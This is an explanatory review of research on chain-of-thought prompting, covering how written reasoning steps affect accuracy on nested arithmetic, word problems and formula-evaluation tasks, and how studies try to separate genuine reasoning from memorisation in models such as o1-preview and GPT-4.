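In 2026, Kurtulush measured how the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting changes as problems need more steps. He tested three open models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and on all 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming test. For direct answers, he told the models to give only the answer and cut them off after 32 tokens. The limit was 64 tokens for MATH, a set of competition problems, and 256 for HumanEval, where the answer is code. For chain of thought, he allowed 2,048 tokens.

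On GSM8K and MATH, writing steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points in all three models. On MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it raised accuracy by 0 to 4.6 points. Sprague and colleagues also found larger gains on mathematics.

Kurtulush then sorted the mathematical problems by how many steps they need. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Benchmark and method | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
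|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K, written steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| MATH, direct | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH, written steps | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

Direct answering gets much worse as the number of steps grows, while accuracy with written steps falls by only about five points. A GSM8K problem is in effect a small nested expression written in prose, so this is the best evidence outside formulas that models struggle to do long calculations before their first word. (The last GSM8K column covers only 14 problems, and the 7.1% is a single correct answer.)

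Kurtulush interprets the trend as an effect of serial depth, but his measure is coarser. He counts the calculations in the reference solutions for GSM8K and the equations in those for MATH. These counts include operations that could be done in parallel, so they mix a problem's size with its depth. For example, evaluating [MAX [MIN 2 4] [MIN 3 5]] takes three operations but has a serial depth of two. Separating size from depth would require varying depth while keeping the number of operations fixed, which is simple with generated formulas and hard with word problems.

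The study has other weaknesses, most of which Kurtulush lists himself:

- **Contamination.** The models score 82% to 95% on ARC-Challenge when they answer directly, although in 2018 no system did significantly better than guessing on it. They may have seen these questions in training. With scores so high, there is also little room for written steps to help, so the near-zero gain doesn't prove that the questions need no serial work. For GSM8K he ran a check with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems. The gain stayed at 60 to 65 points, which makes it unlikely that recalled answers produced it.
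- **Output caps.** A limit of 32 tokens is not a single forward pass, and it could in principle cut off a correct answer. Fewer than 1% of the direct answers were unreadable, though, so truncation can't account for gaps of 60 points. The limit of 256 tokens on HumanEval leaves plenty of room for intermediate work, and a comparison there says little about answering in one pass.
- **Computation.** The long answers contain intermediate results and also use far more computation. The experiment can't tell which of the two helps.
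- **Task labels.** Kurtulush assigned each benchmark to a type of problem from complexity theory and had another language model, Gemma-2-27B, label a sample of the questions independently. The two agreed on 96% of GSM8K questions but on only 1.5% of ARC questions and 4.3% of HumanEval problems. Overall agreement (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give) was far below the 0.7 he had set as a target. He argues that the grouping by depth survives these disagreements. But complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so no fixed list of questions belongs to one, and the labels are at best an analogy.

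He had also predicted, in a plan registered before most of the experiments, that written steps would lower accuracy on MMLU. An early draft in May seemed to confirm this, but the drop came from a scoring error. The scoring program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, so a model that discussed the options in order was always recorded as answering "A". The drop disappeared once he fixed the program. Any study that compares one-letter answers with paragraphs risks errors like this.

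One drop in accuracy remained after the corrections. On HumanEval, writing out steps lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 74.4% to 45.7% but raised the larger Qwen's from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush does not explain the drop.

### Tasks where writing steps lowers accuracy

Psychologists have long known that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used such tasks to identify where a chain of thought might harm language models. They selected six and predicted worse performance on the three where the difficulty seemed to come from language itself rather than from a human limitation such as a small working memory.

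The largest drop in accuracy was 36.3 points, for o1-preview on a task called artificial grammar learning. The model is given 15 words from a hidden finite-state grammar and has to decide whether a new word belongs to it. Such a grammar is a set of points joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and a "word" belongs to it if following arrows from start to finish spells that word. Half the new words belong to the grammar and the other half are words from the grammar with one letter changed, so guessing would give 50%. On a random sample of 440 problems, GPT-4o answered 94.0% correctly without written steps, and o1-preview answered 57.7% correctly.

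The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so that gap alone doesn't show that reasoning lowered accuracy. Better evidence comes from GPT-4o itself, whose accuracy on the full set of 4,400 problems fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when Liu and colleagues asked it to think step by step. Six of the seven other models, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also lost accuracy, though by less than nine points. Having GPT-4o explore several lines of reasoning and choose among them barely helped.

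This task and ListOps both use strings of characters governed by exact rules, but a ListOps prompt states the rules, so the model only has to apply them. The grammar prompt gives examples of a rule that is hard to describe in words. A model that writes steps has to guess a description and then judge the new word by it, and a bad guess ruins the answer however carefully the model applies it. The drop is therefore no evidence that reasoning would harm o1-preview on nested expressions.

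A second task supports this interpretation. Models had to learn arbitrary labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour predicted it perfectly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn all ten labels when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote steps first. Liu and colleagues think the written reasoning probably led it to rely on the 80% feature, even though the correct labels were already in its prompt. On the third task, picking out a face from five candidates, writing steps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2%.

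The effect reversed on a logical task, judging whether two statements contradict each other. On one set of statements, GPT-4o got 53.2% right when it answered directly, hardly better than guessing, and 93.9% right when it wrote out its steps. The preprint described the effect on the remaining two tasks as neutral or positive. In the published version, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) more cautiously call the effects outside the three main tasks mixed, with some losses.

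Later reasoning models show similar weaknesses. On a comparable grammar task, *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found GPT-4o generally more accurate than o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, although the statistical evidence was only moderate. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of commonsense trick questions, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some questions about physics and wording, where a model sometimes started with the correct answer and then abandoned it while reasoning.

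Longer reasoning can also be correlated with failure because hard questions take longer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) addresses this for questions about what other people believe. Long deliberation was correlated with wrong answers there too, and limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the errors.

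*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. It also reports that reasoning models sometimes write tens or hundreds of times more than other models on trivial problems, for little gain, and that some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. A researcher who wants an answer without reasoning from such a model therefore has to check the output or switch the reasoning off.

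## What did o1-preview show on nested formulas?

In their 2025 study of term rewriting, Petruzzellis and colleagues tested o1-preview and GPT-4 on nested formulas. Their main aim was to show that a small neural system they had designed could learn to evaluate such formulas, and they used the two OpenAI models for comparison. OpenAI gave them free access to both models but had no part in the design or analysis. Petruzzellis (2024), the lead author, reports the same experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic reasoning in large language models and neuro-symbolic architectures*, and interprets them more cautiously there.

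### The formulas

Three of the four tasks (ListOps, arithmetic and algebra) are close to those in the group's earlier GPT-4 study. The fourth is logic. Its formulas combine AND, OR and NOT with True, False and letters that stand for unknown truth values, and each one reduces to a single letter or to True or False. The formula below has the same shape as one of the article's examples, with a nesting depth of five, and reduces to p:

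```
((p AND (True AND (p OR (q AND False)))) AND (True OR (False AND (r OR (s AND True)))))
```

The right half of the formula begins with "True OR", so it is True whatever comes after, and a reader can skip the rest of that half. Depth therefore overstates how much work it takes to evaluate some logic formulas.

A program generates the formulas to a chosen depth and nests each level in two places. The logic example therefore has one operation at the top and two at each level below, or nine in all. A formula of depth twelve built this way has 23 operations.

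In the other domains the formulas seem to grow much faster. If both operands of every arithmetic operation above the lowest level are themselves operations, a formula of depth d contains 2ᵈ - 1 operations, which is 63 at depth six. The article's wording also fits a pattern of two operations per level, but Petruzzellis and colleagues added a special mechanism for arithmetic formulas longer than 125 tokens, which supports the faster growth. In their notation, a formula of depth six would have about 250 tokens with 63 operations, but only about 45 with two operations per level.

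The test set contains 3,000 formulas, 100 for each task at each depth. Depths run from one to six for ListOps, arithmetic and algebra, and from one to twelve for logic. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the target exactly.

Exact matching can penalise a model for reasons other than difficulty with nesting. In arithmetic and algebra, every intermediate result keeps only its sign and last two digits. For ((60+50)-20), the rule turns 110 into 10, so the correct answer is -10, while a model that computes the ordinary value gets 90. Because each extra operation is another chance for the two methods to diverge, a model that overlooked the rule would do worse on deeper formulas even if it never miscalculated. The group's arithmetic prompt for Llama 2 stated the rule explicitly, but the 2025 article includes only a ListOps prompt.

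Algebra has a similar problem, because 40axy and 40xya are the same term. In *A Neural Rewriting System to Solve Algorithmic Problems*, Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024) used algebra software to accept GPT-4 answers that were equivalent to the correct one. The 2025 article mentions only exact matches.

### A system that solves one operation at a time

The group's own program is called the Neural Rewriting System. It has three modules, which run in a loop. For the formula (12+(3-(4+5))), one round goes like this:

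1. The Selector takes in the formula and outputs a leaf operation, (4+5).
2. The Solver takes in the leaf operation and outputs its value, 9.
3. The Combiner finds (4+5) in the formula and replaces it with 9, which gives (12+(3-9)).

The new formula goes back to the Selector, and the loop continues until only a plain value is left. The Solver then outputs a stop symbol.

The Selector and the Solver are small transformers that the researchers trained separately. The Combiner needs no training. It slides the leaf operation along the formula, finds where every token matches, and makes the substitution with ordinary code.

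The Solver never receives more than one operation, so only the Selector has to cope with long formulas. Petruzzellis and colleagues adapted it for this in several ways:

- Each token can draw only on the two or three tokens on either side of it. A leaf operation can be recognised from its immediate surroundings, and the researchers found that wider attention made the Selector worse on long formulas.
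- Transformers need a label for each token's position, and positions beyond those in training often confuse them. The Selector instead gets randomly spaced labels from a range much longer than any training formula, so high labels are already familiar.
- The Selector proposes many candidates. The system discards those that don't occur in the formula and keeps the one with the highest probability.
- For long formulas, the Selector also works on shortened copies that leave out more and more of the beginning.

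The 2025 article also introduces a faster version, FastNRS, whose Selector marks all the leaf operations at once so the Solver can compute them together. On one Nvidia A100 chip, FastNRS evaluated all the test formulas in under four minutes, while the original system needed almost 52 hours. FastNRS was slightly less accurate on some deeper formulas.

The Selector's training set contained formulas of depth one to three and all the intermediate formulas on the way to their answers. The Solver's arithmetic training set had about 30,000 items, which is about a quarter of the 118,803 ways to add, subtract or multiply two integers between -99 and 99, so the Solver could not look up every answer.

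This makes the system a useful point of comparison for stepwise evaluation. Its loop is built in, so we know it follows the right procedure and can trace each failure to a module. In the original system, most Selector errors were leaf operations that weren't in the formula. FastNRS can't make that mistake, because it marks parts of the formula instead of writing them out. Nobody outside OpenAI could diagnose o1-preview's errors this way, because its steps were hidden.

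The comparison system also had two advantages over the OpenAI models. First, its designers supplied the algorithm. They list this among the system's limitations, because it learns to carry out the steps but can't discover the procedure from data. Second, although the system never trained on formulas with depths of four, five and six, its designers used a validation set of such formulas to help choose its settings. They call these depths out-of-distribution, and in three of the four domains they are the greatest depths in the test.

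### How the models ranked

The Neural Data Router served as a second small-scale comparison. Petruzzellis and colleagues trained one for each domain on the same starting formulas as the Selector, but with only the final answer as the target, so it had to work out the intermediate steps internally. It generally did worst even at the depths it had trained on, and its accuracy fell much more steeply on deeper formulas. Earlier experiments in Petruzzellis's thesis suggest that, on arithmetic and algebra, it handled more operands per operation better than deeper nesting.

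The researchers prompted GPT-4 with "Let's think step by step" and took a vote over ten chains of thought per formula. GPT-4 did better than the Neural Data Router but worse than the other general systems, especially on ListOps, arithmetic and algebra.

This model was probably GPT-4, though that isn't entirely clear. The article's abstract and introduction name GPT-4o, a newer model from 2024, but its experiments and results refer to GPT-4. The article also cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and gives an estimate of that model's size, and the thesis names only GPT-4.

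o1-preview was far more accurate than GPT-4. It did not consistently beat the rewriting system:

| Domain | Greatest depth | o1-preview compared with the Neural Rewriting System |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | Similar or less accurate |
| ListOps | 6 | Similar or less accurate |
| Arithmetic | 6 | More accurate at some middle depths, less accurate on the hardest formulas |
| Algebra | 6 | More accurate at some middle depths, less accurate on the hardest formulas |

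The article's abstract describes the group's system as matching or outperforming o1-preview, which leaves out the middle depths where o1-preview was ahead.

Petruzzellis and colleagues show the accuracies only in a plot, in both the article and the thesis, so the ranking is known but the exact gaps are not. The size of the gaps matters because each point in the plot is based on only 100 formulas. If a model gets 90 of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. Two models with accuracies around 80% would need to differ by about 11 points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence.

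The researchers found no significant variation between runs, so they did not report it. However, repeated runs on the same formulas can't measure how much the results depend on which 100 formulas the generator produced. The rewriting system did at least as well on the hardest formulas in all four domains, but this is also weak evidence. If the two systems were equally good and ties were impossible, the rewriting system would still come out ahead in all four domains one time in sixteen.

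### Do the results show that written steps matter?

Petruzzellis and colleagues attribute o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 to its more advanced chain of thought. They write that the results "could provide evidence of the importance of producing explicit reasoning steps". But GPT-4 also wrote out steps, ten times for every formula, so the comparison doesn't test how either model performs without them. They couldn't have tested o1-preview that way, since its reasoning could not be switched off.

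Apart from the difference in reinforcement learning, o1-preview's hidden chains of thought were probably much longer than GPT-4's. The article gives running times of about two hours per domain but no counts of reasoning tokens, so readers can't check whether longer reasoning went with better answers.

The models may also differ in size. Petruzzellis and colleagues list about 1.76 trillion parameters for both, but the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate based on the model's speed, and the o1-preview figure is a guess based on the assumption that OpenAI built it by further training GPT-4. If the baseline was the original GPT-4, o1-preview also had about a year and a half of other improvements.

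The amount of text alone probably doesn't explain the gap. In OpenAI's published results on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt and 13.4% with a vote over 64 attempts. o1-preview solved 44.6% with one attempt. Voting over many chains adds a lot of computation but no serial depth, because no chain can build on another. These scores fit the idea that one long chain helps more than many short ones, but they also fit the idea that reinforcement learning made each step better.

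Two other comparisons are better evidence for explicit steps, and neither involves o1-preview. Petruzzellis's thesis breaks down GPT-4's earlier results by difficulty. For arithmetic with two numbers per operation, these were its scores:

| GPT-4 prompt | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, direct answer | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 97% | 77% | 63% |

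The model and the type of formula are the same in both rows, and only the prompt differs. (The scores in the second row are all multiples of a thirtieth, so they probably come from 30 formulas each instead of 100. The gaps are far too large for this to matter.)

The other comparison is between the group's system and the Neural Data Router, two small networks that learned from the same starting formulas. The group's system, which works in explicit steps, did much better on deeper formulas. But its Selector also trained on the intermediate formulas, and its designers had built the loop in. The result shows that a stepwise procedure can help small networks solve formulas much deeper than those in their training data, but not that a network free to write out steps will find such a procedure by itself.

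### Does the drop show a lack of systematic reasoning?

Petruzzellis and colleagues also write that o1-preview's lower accuracy on complex formulas "might suggest a fundamental lack of systematic reasoning capabilities", and they point to work on memorisation in mathematical word problems. A program that evaluates formulas doesn't become less accurate on deeper ones, so one might expect the same of o1-preview if it had really learned the procedure.

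The group's own system is a counterexample. It follows the correct procedure by construction, but Petruzzellis and colleagues reported in 2024 that its first version's accuracy dropped dramatically on the hardest arithmetic and algebra formulas. The mistakes came from its imperfect modules.

Even rare slips have a large effect at these sizes. Suppose an arithmetic formula has 2ᵈ - 1 operations, slips are independent and any slip makes the answer wrong. A model that always follows the right procedure would then score:

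| Accuracy per operation | Depth 3 (7 operations) | Depth 4 (15) | Depth 5 (31) | Depth 6 (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 99% | 93% | 86% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 70% | 46% | 20% | 4% |

One could test whether o1-preview's errors fit this pattern. If it scored 90% at depth four, a constant error rate per operation would predict about 64% at depth six. A much lower score would mean that the rate had risen.

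The crossover in arithmetic and algebra seems to show that o1-preview's error rate per operation rose with formula size. If two systems each have a constant error rate per operation, the one with the lower rate is ahead at every depth. But o1-preview was ahead at some middle depths and behind on the hardest formulas, so unless this is noise, at least one of the error rates must have changed with the size of the formula. The Selector is also less accurate on long formulas than on short ones, so the rewriting system's own error rate probably rose, and o1-preview's must then have risen faster. This is the best argument I can construct for the group's conclusion, but they don't make it.

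Copying errors are a more ordinary explanation for a rising error rate, though. A model that rewrites the whole remaining formula at every step, as in the worked solutions of Feng and colleagues, writes about 450 tokens for 15 operations (depth four) and about 7,900 for 63 (depth six). If such a model always follows the right procedure but miscopies tokens at a low, constant rate, and it scores 90% at depth four, it will score only about 16% at depth six. The Neural Rewriting System avoids these errors because its Combiner leaves the rest of the formula untouched. A small system with a perfect copying mechanism could therefore overtake a much stronger model on the longest formulas even if both followed the same procedure.

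A sound procedure could therefore score anywhere from 16% to 64% at depth six, depending on how the model wrote out its steps, which were hidden. The small samples widen this range. A score of 90 out of 100 could mean a true accuracy of 83% to 94%, so even the prediction that assumes a constant error rate per operation ranges from 46% to 77%.

o1-preview may also have run out of output tokens on some formulas. A chain of 7,900 tokens is well below its limit, but two-digit numbers and minus signs may need several tokens each, and a model that checks its work writes more.

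Results on easy formulas would have helped to narrow this down, because a formula with a single operation directly measures how often a model miscalculates. The group had used such formulas to find out where Llama 2 went wrong. They skipped them for o1-preview on the grounds that simple formulas are trivial for this type of model. That is plausible, but the difference between 99% and 99.9% per operation is the difference between 53% and 94% at depth six. (The article gives two versions of what they skipped. According to the main text, o1-preview received only the out-of-distribution formulas, which start at depth four. According to the appendix, it received everything from depth three.)

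The term "out-of-distribution" also means little for o1-preview. Petruzzellis and colleagues set the boundary at depth three because their own training set ended there. OpenAI mentions "reasoning data" in its system card but doesn't specify the kinds of problems it contained, so formulas of depth six may have been common in o1-preview's training or absent from it. The test can therefore show how o1-preview's accuracy changes with formula size, but not whether the model was going beyond its training data.

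The Selector had trained on about 1.8 million formulas from these four domains, while o1-preview had only a prompt. Even so, the general model came close to the specialised one, and Petruzzellis and colleagues call o1-preview's ability to solve very complex formulas surprising.

A more modest version of their conclusion is well supported. OpenAI said that training had taught o1-preview to notice and correct its mistakes. If it had done so reliably, errors would not have built up even in formulas with dozens of operations. The drop in accuracy shows that it didn't correct them reliably enough, whatever procedure it was following. In his thesis, Petruzzellis writes that he can't claim o1-preview reasons as well as a classical algorithm on such formulas, but that it is still hard to draw definitive conclusions about the potential of the new kind of training.

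That caution was sensible, because o1-preview was an early version. In its post announcing the model, OpenAI reported that the full o1 solved 74.4% of the AIME problems with one attempt, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, and later reasoning models have improved much further. The experiment can no longer be repeated, but if the group's saved answers still exist, they could show whether the wrong ones were nearly correct, ordinary values with the digits cut too late, or empty.

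## How can reasoning be told apart from memorisation?

Petruzzellis and colleagues suggested that o1-preview lacked systematic reasoning, citing a study by Apple researchers who argued that language models imitate solution steps from their training data. If models did this with nested expressions, they could write out tidy reductions without having a procedure that works on new expressions. Testing this requires first working out what a model could have memorised, because each control detects only some kinds of memorisation.

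### What a model could have stored

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorisation narrowly, as reproducing text from training almost token for token. That covers whole questions with their answers. A model can also store more general things that help it answer without working everything out:

| What the model has stored | Example | A change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
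| A whole item | [MIN [MAX 2 4] 3] is 3 | Change a digit |
| A template for one kind of problem | How to solve a MIN with one MAX inside it | Add a level or move a bracket |
| A table of leaf operations | -16 × -37 gives 92 | Change what the operators mean |
| A bias towards frequent answers | MIN lists usually come to 0 or 1 | Use expressions with unusual answers |

A model can memorise the table of leaf operations and still reason. People who do long multiplication on paper have memorised their times tables, and the network in Feng and colleagues' proof also looks up the result of every operation.

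A large model could easily store this table for the arithmetic task. The task has 118,803 leaf operations (199 × 199 pairs of operands for each of three operators), which would take up little more than a megabyte as plain text.

The next level up is far too big. If both operands of the outer operation are leaf operations, there are 3 × 118,803² formulas, or about 42 billion. Covering them all would take hundreds of billions of tokens of training text, and a third full level has about 5 × 10²¹ formulas. (Lopsided formulas, with one leaf operation and one plain number, are less numerous. There are about 142 million, and a model could conceivably have stored some of those.)

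Because the task cuts every intermediate result back to two digits, the same 118,803 entries are enough for a formula of any depth. A model that knows them all still has to find the leaf operations, do them in a valid order and put each result in the right place, and nested formulas test whether it can.

ListOps is much smaller. With two digits per list, there are only 300 leaf operations and 270,000 formulas with two full levels. A model could have memorised these, so testing it on freshly generated formulas this small doesn't rule out memorisation.

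### Correct answers without evaluating the inner lists

A model can also be right without either a stored answer or a sound procedure. In the ListOps example from the first section, picking the smallest plain digit in the outer list is enough:

```
[MIN [MAX 2 4 5 6 7] [SM 1 0 2 9 3] 2 1 3]
```

Shortcuts often give the right answer on formulas like this one. Suppose the formulas are random but have the same shape, with all three operators equally likely in each position. A model that ignores the inner lists and applies the outer operator to the three plain digits will be right about 61% of the time when the outer operator is MIN or MAX and 11% of the time when it is SM, or about 44% overall. A model that reads only the outer operator, and answers 0 for MIN and 9 for MAX, scores about 37%. GPT-4's direct answers scored between 33% and 46% on ListOps. The comparison is loose because those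 formulas had a mixture of other shapes, but scores in that range are poor evidence that a model evaluated anything nested.

The usual remedy is to balance the answers so that every digit is correct equally often for each operator. A model can then no longer score well by always answering 0 for MIN. Balancing does much less against a model that ignores the inner lists, because when three of five similar values are plain digits, the smallest value will be among those three at least 60% of the time, whatever its value.

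A stricter remedy is to keep only formulas whose answer changes when the inner lists are deleted. Changing the plain digits above to 8, 9 and 6 produces such a formula, since the correct answer is then 5 and the shortcut gives 6. But this filter adds a new regularity, because for MIN and MAX the answer now always comes from an inner list. It seems safer to run a few such shortcuts as baselines on the same formulas and report their scores next to the model's.

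### New numbers in old problems

Testing a model on newly generated problems rules out stored answers when there are many possible problems. The model could still be using a stored template, because a model that has memorised a method for one kind of problem can apply it to new numbers.

The Apple study used this control on word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a version with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, all with step-by-step prompts. Here are four of them:

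| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had been in the training data, and hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

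The o1-preview results are weak evidence that the model relied on memorised GSM8K templates. Its accuracy dropped from 96.0% to 92.7%, but the first figure comes from only 100 original problems and is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 98%. The model also did slightly better on problems with one or two extra clauses than on those without them, whereas a model relying on templates should have done worst on the longer problems.

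The statistics for the other models have the same weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared scores on the 50 new sets with the score on the original problems, treating the original score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, used a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. A test on groups of seven unrelated models still found weak evidence of a general decline. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, though they don't share those assumptions.

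The new problems also contain larger numbers. In the Apple researchers' example, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template only allows totals from 100 to 500. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's whole drop on the benchmark, although it comes from a single template.

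Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a method that doesn't treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. They found a significant drop in eight models, but adjusting for the size of the numbers made it insignificant in four of them. They then changed the style of the worked examples in the prompt and concluded that only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. None of the 20 is a reasoning model and all have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about o1-preview or anything newer. They do show that the effect of harder arithmetic can easily be mistaken for a lack of reasoning. New nested formulas should therefore use operands from the same range as the familiar ones.

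### Clauses that don't matter

Accuracy drops much more when a problem includes irrelevant clauses, and the same critics found this drop significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks some kiwis, five of which are smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five from the total. In another, a shopper pays today's prices, though prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

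*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this part with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote a new distracting clause for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that some of a player's three-point baskets had later been counted as two-pointers. On the 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points for each model, which is not significantly different from no drop.

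GPT-4o was also in the original study, so this is not just newer models doing better. The result suggests, but does not prove, that much of the 2024 drop came from unclear questions. A sample of 117 can easily miss a drop of a few points, and a filter run by a language model may remove clauses that confuse language models but wouldn't confuse a person. A second model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drops were insignificant with that selection too.

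o1-preview's mistake about last year's prices is harder to excuse, since the problem asks what the shopper should pay now. But a misread sentence has no close equivalent in a nested formula, where the brackets fix the role of every number.

### Famous problems and obscure ones

Another way to test for memorisation is to compare a model's accuracy on well-known problems with its accuracy on equally hard ones that it is less likely to have seen. In *OpenAI-o1 AB Testing*, Li, Luo and Pan (2024) ran this test on o1-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview. They used 60 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are widely available online, and 60 from the Chinese national team's training camp, which are harder to find. Among the problems that don't ask for a proof, o1-mini correctly answered 19 of 37 from the Olympiad (51.4%) and 24 of 50 from the training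 camp (48.0%). Li, Luo and Pan found no significant evidence that the model relied on memorised solutions.

The paper's test could hardly have detected a difference between famous and other problems. The printed formula for the test statistic omits the number of problems, and by that formula even a gap between 90% and 10% would not be significant. A standard calculation gives the same conclusion, but its range for the true difference is roughly -18 to +25 points, so the data fit either a large advantage or a large disadvantage on famous problems.

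The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally hard, and it counts an answer as correct without a proof. In one case, o1-mini found all the solutions to an equation by trying small numbers. A score based on final answers can't distinguish this from recall or derivation.

Nested formulas avoid the problem of matching difficulty, because the same program can generate as many as the experimenter wants. But outsiders can't know which formulas a company has trained on, so there is no obvious equivalent of the famous set.

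### Renamed operators and unfamiliar rules

Researchers can also change the operators. The mildest change is to rename them, for instance by telling the model that FOO takes the largest item in a list. This exposes a model that depends on having seen the word MAX in formulas. But a model that translates FOO back into MAX can still use everything it has stored about MAX, so renaming does not rule out a memorised table of answers to leaf expressions.

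*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) applied renaming to logic problems. Models were as accurate with the new names as with the familiar ones, provided they had enough room to write, but they approached the problems differently. A tight output limit could therefore make models seem unable to reason with renamed operators.

Giving an operator a new meaning is a harsher test, because the old table now gives wrong answers. The best-known study of this kind is from 2023. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed one convention in each. They called the results counterfactual tasks. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9 a column carries once it reaches nine, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. To check that the models understood the rule, Wu and colleagues also asked them for the number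 that comes after a given one. These are GPT-4's results:

| GPT-4 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number (check) | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Addition, direct answer | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Addition, "Let's think step by step" | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Addition, steps and 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

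GPT-4 could count in base 9 but could not add in it reliably. It added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. A general procedure for addition should work equally well in common and rare bases. In base 10, GPT-4 probably recalled memorised answers, since its direct answers were all correct and writing out steps did not improve them.

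Writing out the steps raised accuracy in three of the unfamiliar bases and lowered it in base 8. It never closed the gap to base 10, though sixteen worked examples closed most of it. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist on a continuum, and noted that models that were more accurate on the familiar version of a task were usually more accurate on the changed one. They also pointed out that the changed task may simply be harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit symbol and sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

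*MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark of arithmetic under altered rules, counts correct answers and also how often a model gives the answer that would be right under ordinary arithmetic. Frequent errors of this second kind suggest that the model is relying on memorised arithmetic, because misunderstanding the new rule or making a slip would produce more varied errors. Several open models from the Qwen2.5 series often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter version adapted partly when given examples of the new rules, but weaker models kept reverting even with many examples.

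Reinforcement learning, which was used to train o1-preview, doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on memorisation. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose premises contradict what models normally learn. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. It is not yet known how far this result applies to much larger reasoning models.

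### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of this kind on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The same group had argued earlier that language models are best understood as products of next-word prediction, and should therefore do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. In the 2024 paper, they tested whether a model trained to reason would still do better on likely answers.

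One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but o1-preview decoded 92% of messages correctly when the hidden text was very likely and only 47% when it was very unlikely. Accuracy also rose with the probability of the answer when the task was to decode Pig Latin, reverse a list of words, or swap certain words with their neighbours.

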